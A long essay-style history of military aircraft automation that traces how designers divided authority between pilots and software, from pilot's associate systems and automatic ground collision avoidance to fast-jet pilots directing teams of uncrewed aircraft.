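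The buttons in the Army's helicopter would give a crew some chance of spotting such a misreading. CAMA's designers expected the crew's later actions to correct it, since the software would interpret those actions as new input. That seems adequate when a pilot changes course on purpose and ignores an unnecessary warning, but a pilot who has missed a turn without realising it will not do anything to correct the software.

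CAMA had much less freedom to act on its conclusions than Onken's second requirement might suggest. When a mission entered an area covered by hostile radar, a planner took a few seconds to calculate a low-altitude route meant to avoid threats and terrain. The crew could accept, modify or reject the route. CAMA also checked whether every path the aircraft could physically fly would clear the ground. If there was a danger, it gave a warning and calculated an escape path. In the Munich simulator, it could move the flight controls only when the pilot requested it. In the terms used earlier, CAMA mostly gave advice or acted by consent.

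Ten German Air Force transport pilots tested CAMA in that simulator in November 1997 and May 1998. Each flew a full mission three times, after little training on the system. They took off under normal air traffic control, flew at low level past missile sites to a drop zone, and returned through an exit corridor. The researchers added bad weather, crossing traffic, new missile sites, changed corridors and a diversion to another destination, so that pilots could not simply follow the original plan.

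The pilots then rated CAMA on a scale from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), on questions such as whether they always understood its actions and whether it made them aware of their own faults. Lenz and Onken report that the pilots thought it increased safety, mission efficiency and the chance of survival. They do not compare these ratings with flights without CAMA, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the assistant. They also don't report how often it confused errors with intentions, an important omission because the system depends on telling them apart.

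In March 2000, CAMA flew several times on DLR's experimental aircraft ATTAS, again with experienced Air Force transport pilots, its intended users. The flights included ordinary instrument flying and low-level segments, but no real enemy. The team recorded the sensor data and the software's internal states so that it could replay them in Munich. Lenz and Onken call the tests successful, and they expected more that November.

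### Contracts in the Cognitive Cockpit

British researchers started by considering, from the late 1980s, a "Safety Net" that would temporarily take over from a pilot who had blacked out under high acceleration or become disoriented. Taylor, Brown and Dickson, in *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, presented at a NATO symposium in April 2002, recall that pilots cautiously accepted the idea but worried about its reliability and tactical usefulness. They also recall that the need to override the pilot's authority "proved hard to sell".

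The Cognitive Cockpit was a three-year Ministry of Defence project to find ways of helping pilots short of full automation. One module assessed the aircraft and its surroundings and recommended actions. Another estimated the pilot's mental state from brain activity, heart rate, eye movements and behaviour. A third, the Tasking Interface Manager, combined this information with the mission plan and controlled which tasks the computer performed. Its designers drew on the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate for the idea that pilots should be able to give tasks to the automation much as they would to a skilled crew member.

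Monitoring the pilot's body went beyond what the American associates had done. *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition* (Miller and Dorneich, 2006) describes associates as predecessors of "augmented cognition", in which a system adapts to measurements of its user's mental state.

Authority in the Cognitive Cockpit depended on a framework called PACT (pilot authorisation and control of tasks). It had six levels, named partly after army terms for support between units. Researchers later used it for uncrewed aircraft.

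| PACT level | What the computer does | What the pilot does | Nearest term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, Commanded | Nothing | Performs the task | Pilot alone |
| 1, At Call | Advises only on request | Asks for advice and acts | Advice |
| 2, Advisory | Advises | Decides whether to take the advice and acts | Advice |
| 3, In Support | Advises, then acts if authorised | Authorises the action | Consent |
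| 4, Direct Support | Acts unless the pilot revokes the action | Can revoke it | Veto |
| 5, Automatic | Acts | Can interrupt | Automatic |

While planning the mission, the pilot gave each task or group of tasks a level. Taylor and colleagues call the result a contract. The pilot could change it in flight by voice, by touch screen or with controls on the throttle and stick. A contract could also include rules under which the level changed automatically. For example, chaff release might start at level 5, with permission to drop to 4, 2 or 0 if less than 30% of the chaff remained, but never to 3 or 1. The pilot could view these conditions in flight.

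The project's demonstration scenario shows several contracts operating almost at once. A single aircraft is flying home at low level, about five minutes after attacking an airfield, when an SA-8 missile system's radar detects it. Over about six seconds, the software starts working through this plan:

| Task | PACT level | If the pilot does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Jam the radar | 3 | No jamming |
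| Turn to put the radar on the aircraft's side | 2 | No turn |
| Release chaff | 5, falling to 4 | The software releases chaff |
| Launch a decoy | 3 | No decoy |
| Stop jamming | 5 | The software stops any jamming |

Consent and veto can look the same on a screen, but the pilot could tell them apart by the wording of the messages. "Option jam" meant that an action would lapse without approval, while "About to chaff" meant that one would go ahead unless the pilot cancelled it. This solution is simple, but it depends on the pilot remembering the wording under fire.

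Chaff release dropped to level 4 because the supply was running low. The pilot could then stop the release to save what was left, but the system still released chaff if the pilot did not respond. Wasting chaff matters more when little is left, but a missile hit is still far worse.

Later in the scenario, the chaff system fails and a missile approaches. The computer releases flares automatically. It detects that the pilot is looking down, trying to restart the chaff system, so it repeats a spoken warning until the pilot acknowledges it. It begins an automatic evasion, but the pilot interrupts with a last-ditch manoeuvre five seconds before impact. After a second missile explodes nearby, the aircraft starts losing fuel. The computer suggests dropping the external fuel tanks, but the pilot doesn't respond, so the tanks stay on. It also proposes two routes to another airfield and leaves the choice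 to the pilot.

Squadron Leader Phil O'Dell, a Royal Air Force test pilot, repeatedly flew this part of the scenario successfully for the project's demonstration, which was last shown at Farnborough in March 2001. A test with one pilot in a prepared scenario can establish that the contracts work as intended, but finding out whether people can keep track of who is doing what requires more pilots and unrehearsed situations.

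### When the pilot may not be able to object

For the NATO symposium, Taylor and colleagues extended the scenario on paper to a pilot who becomes disoriented. They cite figures attributing about a fifth of the US Air Force's most severe accidents between 1991 and 2000, and 60 deaths, to spatial disorientation.

In their extension, the computer detects that the pilot is under stress, staring down at the new route and losing altitude. Under rules the pilot agreed to before takeoff, it raises electronic countermeasures and flares from level 3 to level 4. It lowers missile-avoidance manoeuvres from level 3 to level 2 because fuel is low. When the pilot asks for an explanation, the display reads "Reduced pilot capacity".

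Moving from level 3 to level 4 replaces the pilot's consent with a veto. The software makes this change when it estimates that the pilot is less able to respond, and so less able to use a veto. In the most serious case that Taylor and colleagues describe, the pilot knows something is wrong but cannot recover. The aircraft has rolled almost upside down and is diving at 1,000 feet above the ground when the flight controls recover it automatically. Taylor and colleagues put this recovery at level 4, which leaves the pilot free to revoke it, but for a pilot who is unconscious or overwhelmed this differs little in practice from level 5.

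The software also has to judge the pilot's condition correctly. Taylor and colleagues consider disorientation most dangerous when pilots don't know they are disoriented. They may be relaxed and behave normally, so physiological measurements reveal very little, and the best evidence is the aircraft's altitude, attitude and flight path. For these cases, Taylor and colleagues propose modest steps, such as warnings to check altitude and a ground collision avoidance system that can act if the pilot authorises it.

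They wanted to keep the pilot involved wherever possible because automatic control can behave unpredictably, and a pilot who has handed over may be slow to take control back or may come to trust the automation too much. They preferred interventions that did not override the pilot, and wanted countermeasures to follow "provably correct pilot agreed plans".

This is a demanding condition for a takeover, and the paper does not provide such a proof. Engineers might be able to prove that chaff release never moves to a level that its contract forbids, or that a recovery manoeuvre clears the ground given accurate data. They could not prove in the same way that the pilot chose sensible rules before takeoff, or that a pattern of brain activity means the pilot is incapacitated, so a system could follow its contract perfectly and still take over from a pilot who was fine.

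### Why displays came first

The next table compares the authority each system had over the six decisions. It includes proposals where they went further than the trials.

| Decision | Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate | CAMA | Cognitive Cockpit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to display | Automatic, with overrides | Automatic warnings and proposals | Automatic messages, more prominent when urgent |
| Emergency protection | Advice on survival | Warning and an escape path | Consent, veto or automatic, by contract |
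| Flying a commanded path | Crew | Consent in the simulator | Pilot, with automatic recovery proposed |
| Planning and tactics | Advice | Consent | Advice on routes |
| Choosing a target | Crew | Not part of the mission | Outside the demonstration |
| Releasing a weapon | Crew | Not part of the mission | Outside the demonstration |

The American helicopter's software had the most freedom over displays, as the Pilot's Associate had. This was partly deliberate. Miller writes that the team had "above all" emphasised gaining pilots' acceptance, and that managing information was a critical goal of the program. It makes sense to start with functions that pilots can easily see and correct.

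Task allocation was missing from the 1998 trial because the team ran short of time and money, not because the designers had chosen to defer it. It was one of the six functions, including page selection, that they explained to pilots, and they had worked out how crews would authorise it. The shortage explains why the team had to drop something, but not why it dropped task allocation rather than, for example, the automatic zoom.

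The most likely reason is that managing displays was easier than allocating tasks. The software only had to identify what the crew was doing and send a command to a screen to choose a page. Choosing who would write a spot report also required a working automatic version of the task and a way for the crew to know who was responsible for it. The team would then have had to train pilots in every permitted division of work. Miller does not give this explanation, but it fits the decisions to drop task allocation and keep the display functions, which could operate with the crew's normal division of work.

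The British project followed a different order. Its demonstration included automatic chaff and flares from the start, because its sponsors wanted to help pilots facing a sudden threat. Display control seems to have come first in the American programs because of the problems their designers were trying to fix and what they could afford to build. The trial had not offered pilots anything more ambitious, so they had no chance to refuse it.

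The same caution applies to weapons. CAMA's transport aircraft had no weapons to release, and the British demonstration began after the attack. Of these systems, only the Army's helicopter took its crews into an attack, and its software recommended a position and brought up the weapons page once the crew had decided to engage.

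## Automatic ground collision avoidance and other defences that act without consent

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is software that detects when a fighter is about to hit the ground, takes control without the pilot's approval, flies the aircraft clear and then returns control. F-16 squadrons have had it since 2014. The British plan for a computer to pull a disoriented pilot out of a dive was never implemented, and CAMA could move the flight controls only at the pilot's request.

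The system deals with "controlled flight into terrain", in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may have blacked out in a hard turn, become disoriented in cloud or been looking at something else. Lockheed Martin developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. Its web page *Auto GCAS* cites Air Force statistics that attribute 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

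Earlier systems only gave warnings. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain that these warnings were prone to false alarms, which reduced pilots' trust, and could not help a pilot who had lost consciousness. An alert pilot might also misread the warning or fly the wrong manoeuvre.

### How the system takes the controls

Skoog, in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, describes the sequence. Skoog managed the project at NASA.

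1. The software takes the aircraft's position and motion from its navigation system and looks up the surrounding ground on a digital terrain map. It needs no extra sensors.
2. It scans the terrain in the aircraft's path, divides it into bands by distance and keeps only the highest point in each band. If a band contains hills of 900, 1,150 and 1,400 feet, the software treats the whole band as 1,400 feet high.
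3. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. The prediction includes a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and a climb. It allows for the aircraft's weight, its load and the available thrust.
4. It compares this path with the terrain profile. As long as a recovery would still clear the ground, it does nothing.
5. At the last moment when a recovery would work, an autopilot takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. Once the aircraft is on a safe path, the pilot gets control back.

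Two arrows on the pilot's head-up display move towards each other as that moment approaches. They inform the pilot but do not require a decision, so the system is automatic in the terms used earlier.

Pilots can switch off automatic ground collision avoidance during operations, as Lyons and colleagues note, and can stop a recovery at any time, according to Airforce Technology. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, reports that the early test team let the pilot override the system in every case because pilots insisted on final authority, but that extensive testing and talks with F-22 test pilots "changed that attitude". The worry about a complete override was probably that a disoriented pilot would feel that the correct manoeuvre was wrong and fight it.

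A pilot who realises they are disoriented can also request the recovery through the Pilot Activated Recovery System. The same autopilot can therefore act on request or automatically.

### The time left in a dive

Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* gives figures for another incident, in March 2021, when an F-22 pilot lost sight of an opponent in a practice dogfight and dived towards the Pacific while searching. When Auto GCAS took over, the aircraft was 4,520 feet above the water, pointing 42 degrees down at about 800 mph, or 1,173 feet per second. It was losing height at

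1,173 × sin 42° ≈ 785 feet per second,

which put it about 5.8 seconds from the water. The time left to act was shorter, because an aircraft keeps descending while it pulls out. The F-22 came within 1,730 feet of the surface, so the recovery used 2,790 feet. At the same rate of descent, it could have begun that recovery only

1,730 ÷ 785 ≈ 2.2 seconds

later and still missed the water.

A simple model gives nearly the same height loss. For an aircraft at constant speed *v*, in a dive at angle *γ*, pulling *n* times the force of gravity,

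height lost = (*v*² ÷ *g*) × ln[(*n* − cos *γ*) ÷ (*n* − 1)].

A 5-g pull-out loses about 2,660 feet of altitude. The loss grows with the square of the speed, so at half the speed it would be about 670 feet.

McDaniel estimates that a busy pilot needs several seconds to react, so a request for consent with 2.2 seconds left would probably expire before this pilot understood it. The request could come sooner, but to allow six seconds for an answer, it would have to appear at about 7,500 feet. A pilot who began the same dive on purpose, intending to pull out at 5,000 feet, would then get an unnecessary request every time.

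If a system needed consent to act, it would treat an unconscious pilot's silence as a refusal, however early it asked. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student who blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet, and was less than four seconds from the ground when the automatic ground collision avoidance system recovered it.

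Some descents do leave time for a warning. In December 2016, an F-22 pilot over the Gulf of Mexico was descending at 9,400 feet per minute without realising it. An alert sounded at 1,540 feet, about ten seconds from the water, and the pilot levelled off unaided.

### Why preventing collisions comes last

Shapiro lists three requirements for the system, in order of priority:

1. **Do no harm.** It must not make the aircraft lose controlled flight, exceed the limits of aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
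2. **Do not interfere.** It must stay in the background while the pilot flies low, attacks ground targets, dogfights or flies in close formation.
3. **Prevent collisions.**

The order of the rules, which puts the system's purpose third, determines what the software does under uncertainty. Skoog's version of the first rule permits a manoeuvre only when there is "reasonable certainty" that it will not make things worse, so if the navigation data look unreliable, the system should not intervene, even though the aircraft might be about to crash.

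The second rule takes priority over the third because pilots can turn the system off. Suppose one version would prevent 98 of every 100 crashes, but its unwanted pull-ups annoy pilots enough that they switch it off on one flight in five. If crashes are equally likely on every flight, it prevents about 78. A version that would prevent only 90 does better if pilots always leave it on. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks avoiding nuisance above recovering the aircraft.

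The designers therefore had to find out how late a takeover must come for pilots not to consider it a nuisance. Lyons and colleagues describe how test pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. Previous efforts had measured nuisance by height above the ground, but this team measured it in time, which worked across different aircraft.

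The result was a "nuisance budget", the interval between the moment when pilots would accept a takeover and the last moment when the hardest possible pull-up would clear the ground. All the system's errors have to fit inside that interval. If it lasts two seconds, an error of half a second in the predicted path uses a quarter of it, and the F-22 in its dive covered nearly 400 feet in half a second. The test program therefore measured the errors from navigation, the terrain map and the autopilot separately.

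Testing such a system requires flying an aircraft toward a mountain. Skoog planned to simulate every run first and to begin the flights with at least four seconds of "available reaction time", which is how much longer a recovery could be delayed before it came too late. For some runs, the crews would then reduce this to 3, 2 and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if they became uncomfortable.

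### Two decades from working system to service

Engineers developed automatic ground collision avoidance from the 1980s on a research aircraft, the AFTI/F-16. Skoog counts 22 years of work, more than 2,500 automatic recoveries and over 40 evaluation pilots. In 1995 the system prevented the loss of the research aircraft.

According to Shapiro, the technology was fully functional by the early 1990s, but the program stopped because of an analysis of accident data. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis listed accidents without hours flown, so nobody could calculate accident rates from it. When he added the hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who were incapacitated or reacted too slowly to avoid the ground. He also calculated that each dollar spent on the system would save $65 worth of aircraft. Skoog's later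 slides give a return of 23 to 1, which suggests that such estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. NLR also credits the expected savings with finally winning support for the technology.

Further tests ended in 2010 after 103 flights. Shapiro counts 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, while Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports more than 2,000 recoveries. It also reports that engineers later adjusted the path predictions and height margins to increase protection and reduce nuisance activations.

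Flight computers also limited which aircraft could use automatic ground collision avoidance. Air & Space Forces Magazine explains that the Air Force laboratory concentrated on fly-by-wire fighters, in which a computer already moves the control surfaces, because engineers could add the system as software. Some older F-16s have analogue flight computers, but Air Force Reserve Command describes digital cards that let them run it too.

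Lockheed Martin's *Life Saving Anti-Collision Software Integrated Into First F-35s* (2019) announced the start of the system's fielding on the F-35 in July 2019, seven years ahead of schedule. NAVAIR's *Auto-GCAS team integrates life-saving system on F-35, wins Collier trophy* reports that a Navy F-35C had flown low through West Virginia the month before to check for false collision warnings.

### How many pilots it has saved

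By the most recent count, the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) attributes this count to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, who announced on 2 December 2026 that Israel's F-16s would get the system. As the maker, Lockheed Martin has an interest in a high figure, but the Air Force's own is close. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Shapiro reports that the Air Force once expected the system to save ten lives over the F-16's remaining service, which both counts already exceed.

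The F-22 saves are additional to these, and here Lockheed Martin's count is lower. The Air Force Safety Center counts three, including the 2016 case in which the pilot responded to the alert. Lockheed Martin counts one, an inverted dive over Alaska in June 2020. Part of the difference is technical. The F-22's version uses a minimum altitude that the pilot sets, while the F-16 and F-35 versions follow the terrain, and the F-22 recorded too little data for the company's usual analysis.

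These totals do not give a success rate, because they come without counts of unwanted recoveries or of crashes the system failed to prevent. The system's designers expected some failures and aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash that had already happened.

An accident in Taiwan illustrates one limit of Auto GCAS. On 6 January 2026 an F-16 without the system disappeared off the east coast. *F-16年初失事 監委：自動防撞地系統難助於導航系統故障* (林, 2026) reports the findings of the Control Yuan, the government's watchdog. The pilot's navigation system had failed, so he followed another aircraft by eye, lost it in cloud and became disoriented. Auto GCAS is designed to protect disoriented pilots, but the Control Yuan concluded that it would have been of little direct help with this kind of fault. That makes sense, since the system needs the aircraft's position to compare its path with a map. Investigators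 had not yet decoded the flight recorder or determined the cause.

自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reports that after the crash Taiwanese officials asked the US Air Force to speed up work on the system, and that the United States released new flight control software for testing in July.

### Why test pilots came to trust it

Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base. The interviews lasted about 20 minutes to an hour, and the researchers searched the recordings for common themes.

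Avoiding false alarms mattered most. The pilots did not want an automated system to interfere with a mission, and they accepted this one much more readily once they saw that it rarely did. They also trusted it because it had worked in tests and because the arrows on the display let them anticipate its action. The recovery was familiar, since pilots learn to escape from a dive the same way, by levelling the wings and pulling up hard.

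This is good evidence about what these pilots valued, but it does not measure how often pilots in ordinary squadrons leave the system on. Test pilots had seen far more recoveries than a squadron pilot would. Skoog and a member of a test unit at Edwards also helped write the study, so it was not independent of the program.

Too much trust is also a risk. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could use the arrows to judge how close to the ground they can go, and fly more aggressively because they expect the system to rescue them. Hamilton, who directed F-35 testing, told the Air Force Research Laboratory that pilots must not use the system "as a crutch". If they did, some recoveries counted as saves would be from risky flying that the system had encouraged.

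### Chaff, flares and missiles

Chaff and flare dispensers commonly let the pilot choose between manual release, semi-automatic release that needs the pilot's consent, and automatic release.

The pilot has as little time here as in a dive, but each release uses part of a limited stock. Suppose an aircraft carries enough for ten responses and half of its missile warnings are false. A pilot in semi-automatic mode approves four in five responses to real missiles and mistakenly approves one in five responses to false warnings.

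| | Automatic | Semi-automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Real missiles answered in the first 10 warnings | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Responses left after 10 warnings | 0 | 5 |
| Real missiles answered in 20 warnings | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Automatic release of countermeasures is better on flights with few warnings, and requiring the pilot's consent is better on flights with many, so it makes sense to let the pilot choose the mode. An unwanted pull-up by Auto GCAS doesn't use up anything needed for the next recovery, so its designers had no similar reason to limit automatic pull-ups.

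More recent work aims to automate missile evasion. Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* describes Have Remy, a project to let fighters use AI to avoid surface-to-air missiles much as Auto GCAS avoids the ground. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) reports that test pilots used AI aboard the experimental X-62A to evade a simulated missile in late 2025.

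Automatic missile avoidance is only partly comparable to Auto GCAS. Terrain is fixed and mapped, and one manoeuvre works in nearly every case, while a missile can turn, and the best way to avoid it may take the aircraft towards another threat or away from its target. A false alarm could therefore cause the mission to fail, and it would be harder to test the software against everything an enemy might do.

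### Does lack of time explain the order?

A common-sense explanation is that people first hand over decisions where there is little time, the action is narrow and a false alarm does little harm. This explanation fits Auto GCAS in service, but it fits other cases less well.

| Function | Little time? | Narrow action? | Cheap false alarm? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground collision avoidance, early 1990s | Yes | Yes | Probably | Not fielded |
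| Ground collision avoidance, from 2014 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Automatic in service |
| Chaff and flares | Yes | Yes | While stocks last | Pilot chooses the mode |
| Choosing display pages in associates | Usually not | Yes | Yes | Automatic in trials |
| Ordinary autopilot | No | Yes | Usually | Automatic in service |

Autopilots and display software took over work that pilots had plenty of time to do, so a lack of time isn't necessary for delegation. The early history of Auto GCAS suggests that it isn't sufficient either. A pilot in a dive had no more time in 1992 than in 2014, yet the Air Force went without the system for about two decades after it first worked. The delay may have been because the early version still produced too many unwanted recoveries, and the later refinements give this explanation some support. But Shapiro blames faulty accident statistics, and the research aircraft's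 rescue in 1995 had not been enough to get the system into service.

Auto GCAS acts without consent because there is too little time to ask for it. With two seconds left and a pilot who may be unconscious, a system that waited for approval would fail in many of the cases it was meant for. The practical choice was between automatic action and a warning, and the Air Force relied on warnings until it had better evidence of the crashes they were failing to prevent.

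The designers also had some control over the risk from false alarms. An unexpected 5-g pull during a low-level attack or in close formation could be dangerous. Engineers made this risk acceptable by delaying the takeover until the last moments, when hardly any pilot would still want to continue the dive.

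## Directing uncrewed aircraft from the cockpit, 2000 to 2015

A fighter's pilot takes back the controls after an automatic recovery, but an uncrewed aircraft has nobody aboard to do so. Someone elsewhere can steer it by radio, but a pilot flying a fighter can't also fly a second aircraft by hand. The associates of the 1990s had mostly left the flying to the crew, but designers who wanted pilots to direct uncrewed aircraft had to delegate it from the start. The remaining debate was about whether to delegate decisions on tasks, targets and weapons.

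Some planners expected to delegate nearly everything. The National Academies' *Review of ONR's Uninhabited Combat Air Vehicles Program* (2000) describes the long-term vision of the Office of Naval Research, which funds research for the US Navy. People would give guidance only from the highest level of command, and software agents would handle all the details, including takeoff. The aircraft would find, identify and track enemies, and in some circumstances might also carry out the strikes.

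### From the Apache to an aircraft without a crew

In October 1999 Boeing named its Unmanned Combat Air Vehicle (UCAV) as one possible use for the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, along with the Joint Strike Fighter, ground vehicles and airliners. Aviation Week's *Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate data set for shift to UCAV program* reports that the Army and Boeing passed on the results for integration soon afterward, once the sixth and final year of work was over.

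Lopez reports in Flight International that, according to Boeing officials, the software would be part of the UCAV's ground control station, where an operator would use it to plan routes and to plan and carry out missions. Lopez adds that related automation might later go on the aircraft so that it could respond instantly to an unplanned event such as a missile launch.

In the ground station, the software would do roughly what it had done in the helicopter, offering plans to a person. On the uncrewed aircraft, an instant response would leave no time for anyone to look at a plan, so the software would act automatically instead of advising. Moving the software to another aircraft could therefore give it more authority, even if nobody had found that it made better decisions there.

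The Army also wanted the associate for its original purpose. It planned to install the system in 218 rebuilt Apaches from 2007 and was considering it for a command version of the Black Hawk helicopter.

### Two names for each setting

Two DARPA schemes of 2001 for uncrewed combat aircraft each had four settings, with different names for much the same arrangements.

| One scheme | The other scheme | Nearest term |
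|---|---|---|
| Manual | Manual | Person alone |
| Consent | Permissive | Consent |
| Exception | Veto | Veto |
| Automate | Autonomous | Automatic |

"Permissive" means that the aircraft needs permission. It is the name most likely to mislead, because it sounds like a generous setting. "Exception" has the same sense as in the airline survey's "management by exception".

Neither scheme has a separate setting for advice, although Britain's PACT framework had two. This is probably because advice and consent are hard to tell apart when the operator is not on board. A pilot in a cockpit can follow advice by moving the stick. When an uncrewed aircraft proposes a turn, it has to carry out the turn itself whether the operator types in the new heading or presses "accept". Typing takes more effort, though, and perhaps makes the operator more likely to notice a mistake.

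Later American work applied such settings to separate tasks. *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* describes a control station emulator for several uncrewed aircraft. Its developers started with planning tools that could already do an operator's tasks without help. They implemented the manual and fully autonomous extremes, then defined intermediate levels for four tasks by combining features of both. The intermediate levels took extra work because someone had to decide where a person should step into an otherwise automatic process.

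### One unanswered request

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft is flying at 250 metres per second towards a missile site whose range begins 5 kilometres ahead, so it will be in range in 20 seconds. The software sends the pilot a proposal to turn away, but the pilot is busy and doesn't answer. The veto setting has a time-out of ten seconds.

| Setting | After 10 seconds | After 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
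| Manual | Still on its old course | In range of the missiles |
| Consent, or permissive | Still on its old course, waiting | In range of the missiles |
| Veto, or exception | Begins the turn, 2.5 km from the edge of the missiles' range | Still out of range |
| Automatic | Has already turned | Out of range |

An aircraft keeps moving while it waits for approval, so a designer who chooses consent must also choose what the aircraft does in the meantime. It could fly on, circle or head for home, and any of these is an automatic action that somebody approved before takeoff.

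A longer time-out gives the pilot more chance to object but makes the default action less useful. A level turn at 3 g takes about 2.3 kilometres at this speed, so with a time-out of more than about 11 seconds, the aircraft would come into range before it finished turning.

The pilot may also be silent because an enemy is jamming the radio link and the request never reached the cockpit. In one version of veto, the clock starts when the aircraft sends the request, so the aircraft turns anyway. In another, the clock starts only when the cockpit confirms that the request has arrived. With the link down, it never starts, and the aircraft stays on course as it would under consent. Both versions could be called "veto", and they would give the same result in every test with a working radio.

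The version that acts without confirmation looks better for a turn away from danger. If the request were to fire a weapon, the same rule would let the aircraft attack because the pilot had not answered a request that never reached the cockpit. The US Defense Department issued a directive on autonomous weapons in 2012, more than a decade after Boeing began this work.

### What an Apache's level 4 means

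For teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, Army aviators used another scale, the five levels of interoperability in STANAG 4586, NATO's standard for controlling uncrewed aircraft.

| Level | What the crew can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the drone's images or data through someone else |
| 2 | Receive them directly from the drone |
| 3 | Control its sensors or other payload |
| 4 | Control the whole aircraft except for launch and recovery |
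| 5 | Control launch and recovery too |

Emsopedia, an online reference on electronic warfare, notes that the standard also covers uncrewed vehicles on land and at sea.

These numbers rise as the crew gains control, unlike those on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, which rise as the computer gains control. An Apache crew has level 4 control whether it steers the drone by hand or sends it to search a valley by itself. A report of "level 4" control therefore describes what the crew can command, but not which decisions the drone makes.

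The American work began with getting the two aircraft to exchange data. A company announcement (RF Globalnet, 2005) describes MCAP, an Army project to give its crewed and uncrewed aircraft a common mission computer system. Boeing led the second phase, with an AH-64D Apache as the test bed. The project's manager considered such commonality essential for robust interoperability, and the companies also expected it to lower the aircraft's lifetime costs. The AH-64E, which entered service in the 2010s, gave crews level 4 control of some Army drones, but a shared computer system does not show how much authority crews wanted to give up.

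### A Tornado pilot with four extra aircraft

QinetiQ, a British defence research company, tested the division of authority more directly. For the Ministry of Defence, it converted a BAC 1-11 airliner into a stand-in for an uncrewed combat aircraft. FlightGlobal reports that an onboard computer sent roll, pitch and speed commands to the airliner's autopilot. *In-flight demo of multiple unmanned aircraft autonomy system* (2007) describes a flight in which an operator controlled the 1-11 and directed a group of simulated aircraft at what QinetiQ called a strategic level.

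The next step was to put that operator in a fast jet. In March 2007 one RAF test pilot, Squadron Leader Andy Blythe, flew a Tornado with a modified cockpit from Boscombe Down in Wiltshire. Partway through the flight he took charge of the 1-11 and three simulated aircraft. The Engineer's *Flight plan* explains that the simulated aircraft ran on boxes of hardware in the back of the 1-11, with the same autonomy software. All four appeared on his screens as separate aircraft, and he did not know which one was real.

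The mission was to find and attack simulated moving targets on the ground, and it went roughly as follows:

1. The pilot sent the group to search an area and report anything of interest.
2. The aircraft divided the search among themselves.
3. When one found a possible target, the pilot could order it to take an image and send it to the Tornado.
4. The pilot put the targets in order of priority and authorised the attack.
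5. The aircraft coordinated the simulated bombing.

The pilot therefore still chose the targets and decided whether to fire, but did not decide which aircraft flew where or how they coordinated the attack. *Controlling Teams of Uninhabited Air Vehicles* (Baxter and Horn, 2008) calls this a decision-making partnership between the operator and the team. The software determined much of what the pilot could decide, since he could only prioritise targets that the aircraft had found.

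QinetiQ's team mainly wanted to know how the extra aircraft would affect the pilot's workload. Blythe told Flight International that managing the group was "no more difficult a demand than operating a sensor like a targeting pod", according to *RAF fighter pilot controls four strike aircraft in trial of possible future force package*. This is encouraging, and Blythe was flying a real jet at the time, but it is one test pilot's opinion of a system built for the trial. The published accounts give no measurements of workload or mistakes.

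The trial was also easier than combat in some respects. Innovations Report's *World first as fast jet pilot directs multiple unmanned aircraft* notes that a flight crew stayed aboard the 1-11 for safety, and that the flights were largely in uncontrolled airspace over south-west England. The aircraft stayed within a few tens of kilometres of one another, because the data link might fail at longer range and leave an uncrewed aircraft isolated. Keeping them close was sensible for a test, but it meant the trial provided little evidence about what should happen when a pilot's answer doesn't arrive.

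### Giving orders by task

The Tornado pilot's instruction to search an area is an example of delegating by task. Researchers at the Bundeswehr University Munich, where CAMA had originated, developed this idea for helicopter crews. Uhrmann's doctoral thesis, *Auftragsbasierte Multi-UAV-Führung aus dem Helikoptercockpit durch kognitive Automation*, describes an approach in which a software agent on each drone interprets a task from the crew and breaks it into smaller ones. The agent displays the resulting plan for the crew to check and approve, then carries it out independently.

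In the Munich simulator, German military pilots flew a transport mission in a two-seat helicopter while the commander directed three drones that scouted the route ahead. At the time, a single reconnaissance drone often needed several operators. The researchers reported lower workload and better performance.

*Managing Cockpit Crew Excess Task Load in Military Manned-Unmanned Teaming Missions* (Maiwald, Rauschert and colleagues, 2011) starts from the extreme demands of directing several drones while flying a mission of one's own. Besides the drones' agents, the helicopter crew had an assistant system that recognised what they were doing, estimated their workload and tried to prevent overload. CAMA's designers had pursued a similar aim. The assistant makes the result harder to interpret, because a crew with both kinds of help might do well even if delegation by task had added only a little.

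In another Munich experiment, German Air Force pilots flew a simulated single-seat fighter with several uncrewed combat aircraft. The pilot gave a mission order and assigned roles to the crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The uncrewed aircraft then divided the tasks among themselves without further instructions, and a cockpit assistant helped the pilot fit in with their schedule. The study concluded that one pilot could manage such a group in the mission tested.

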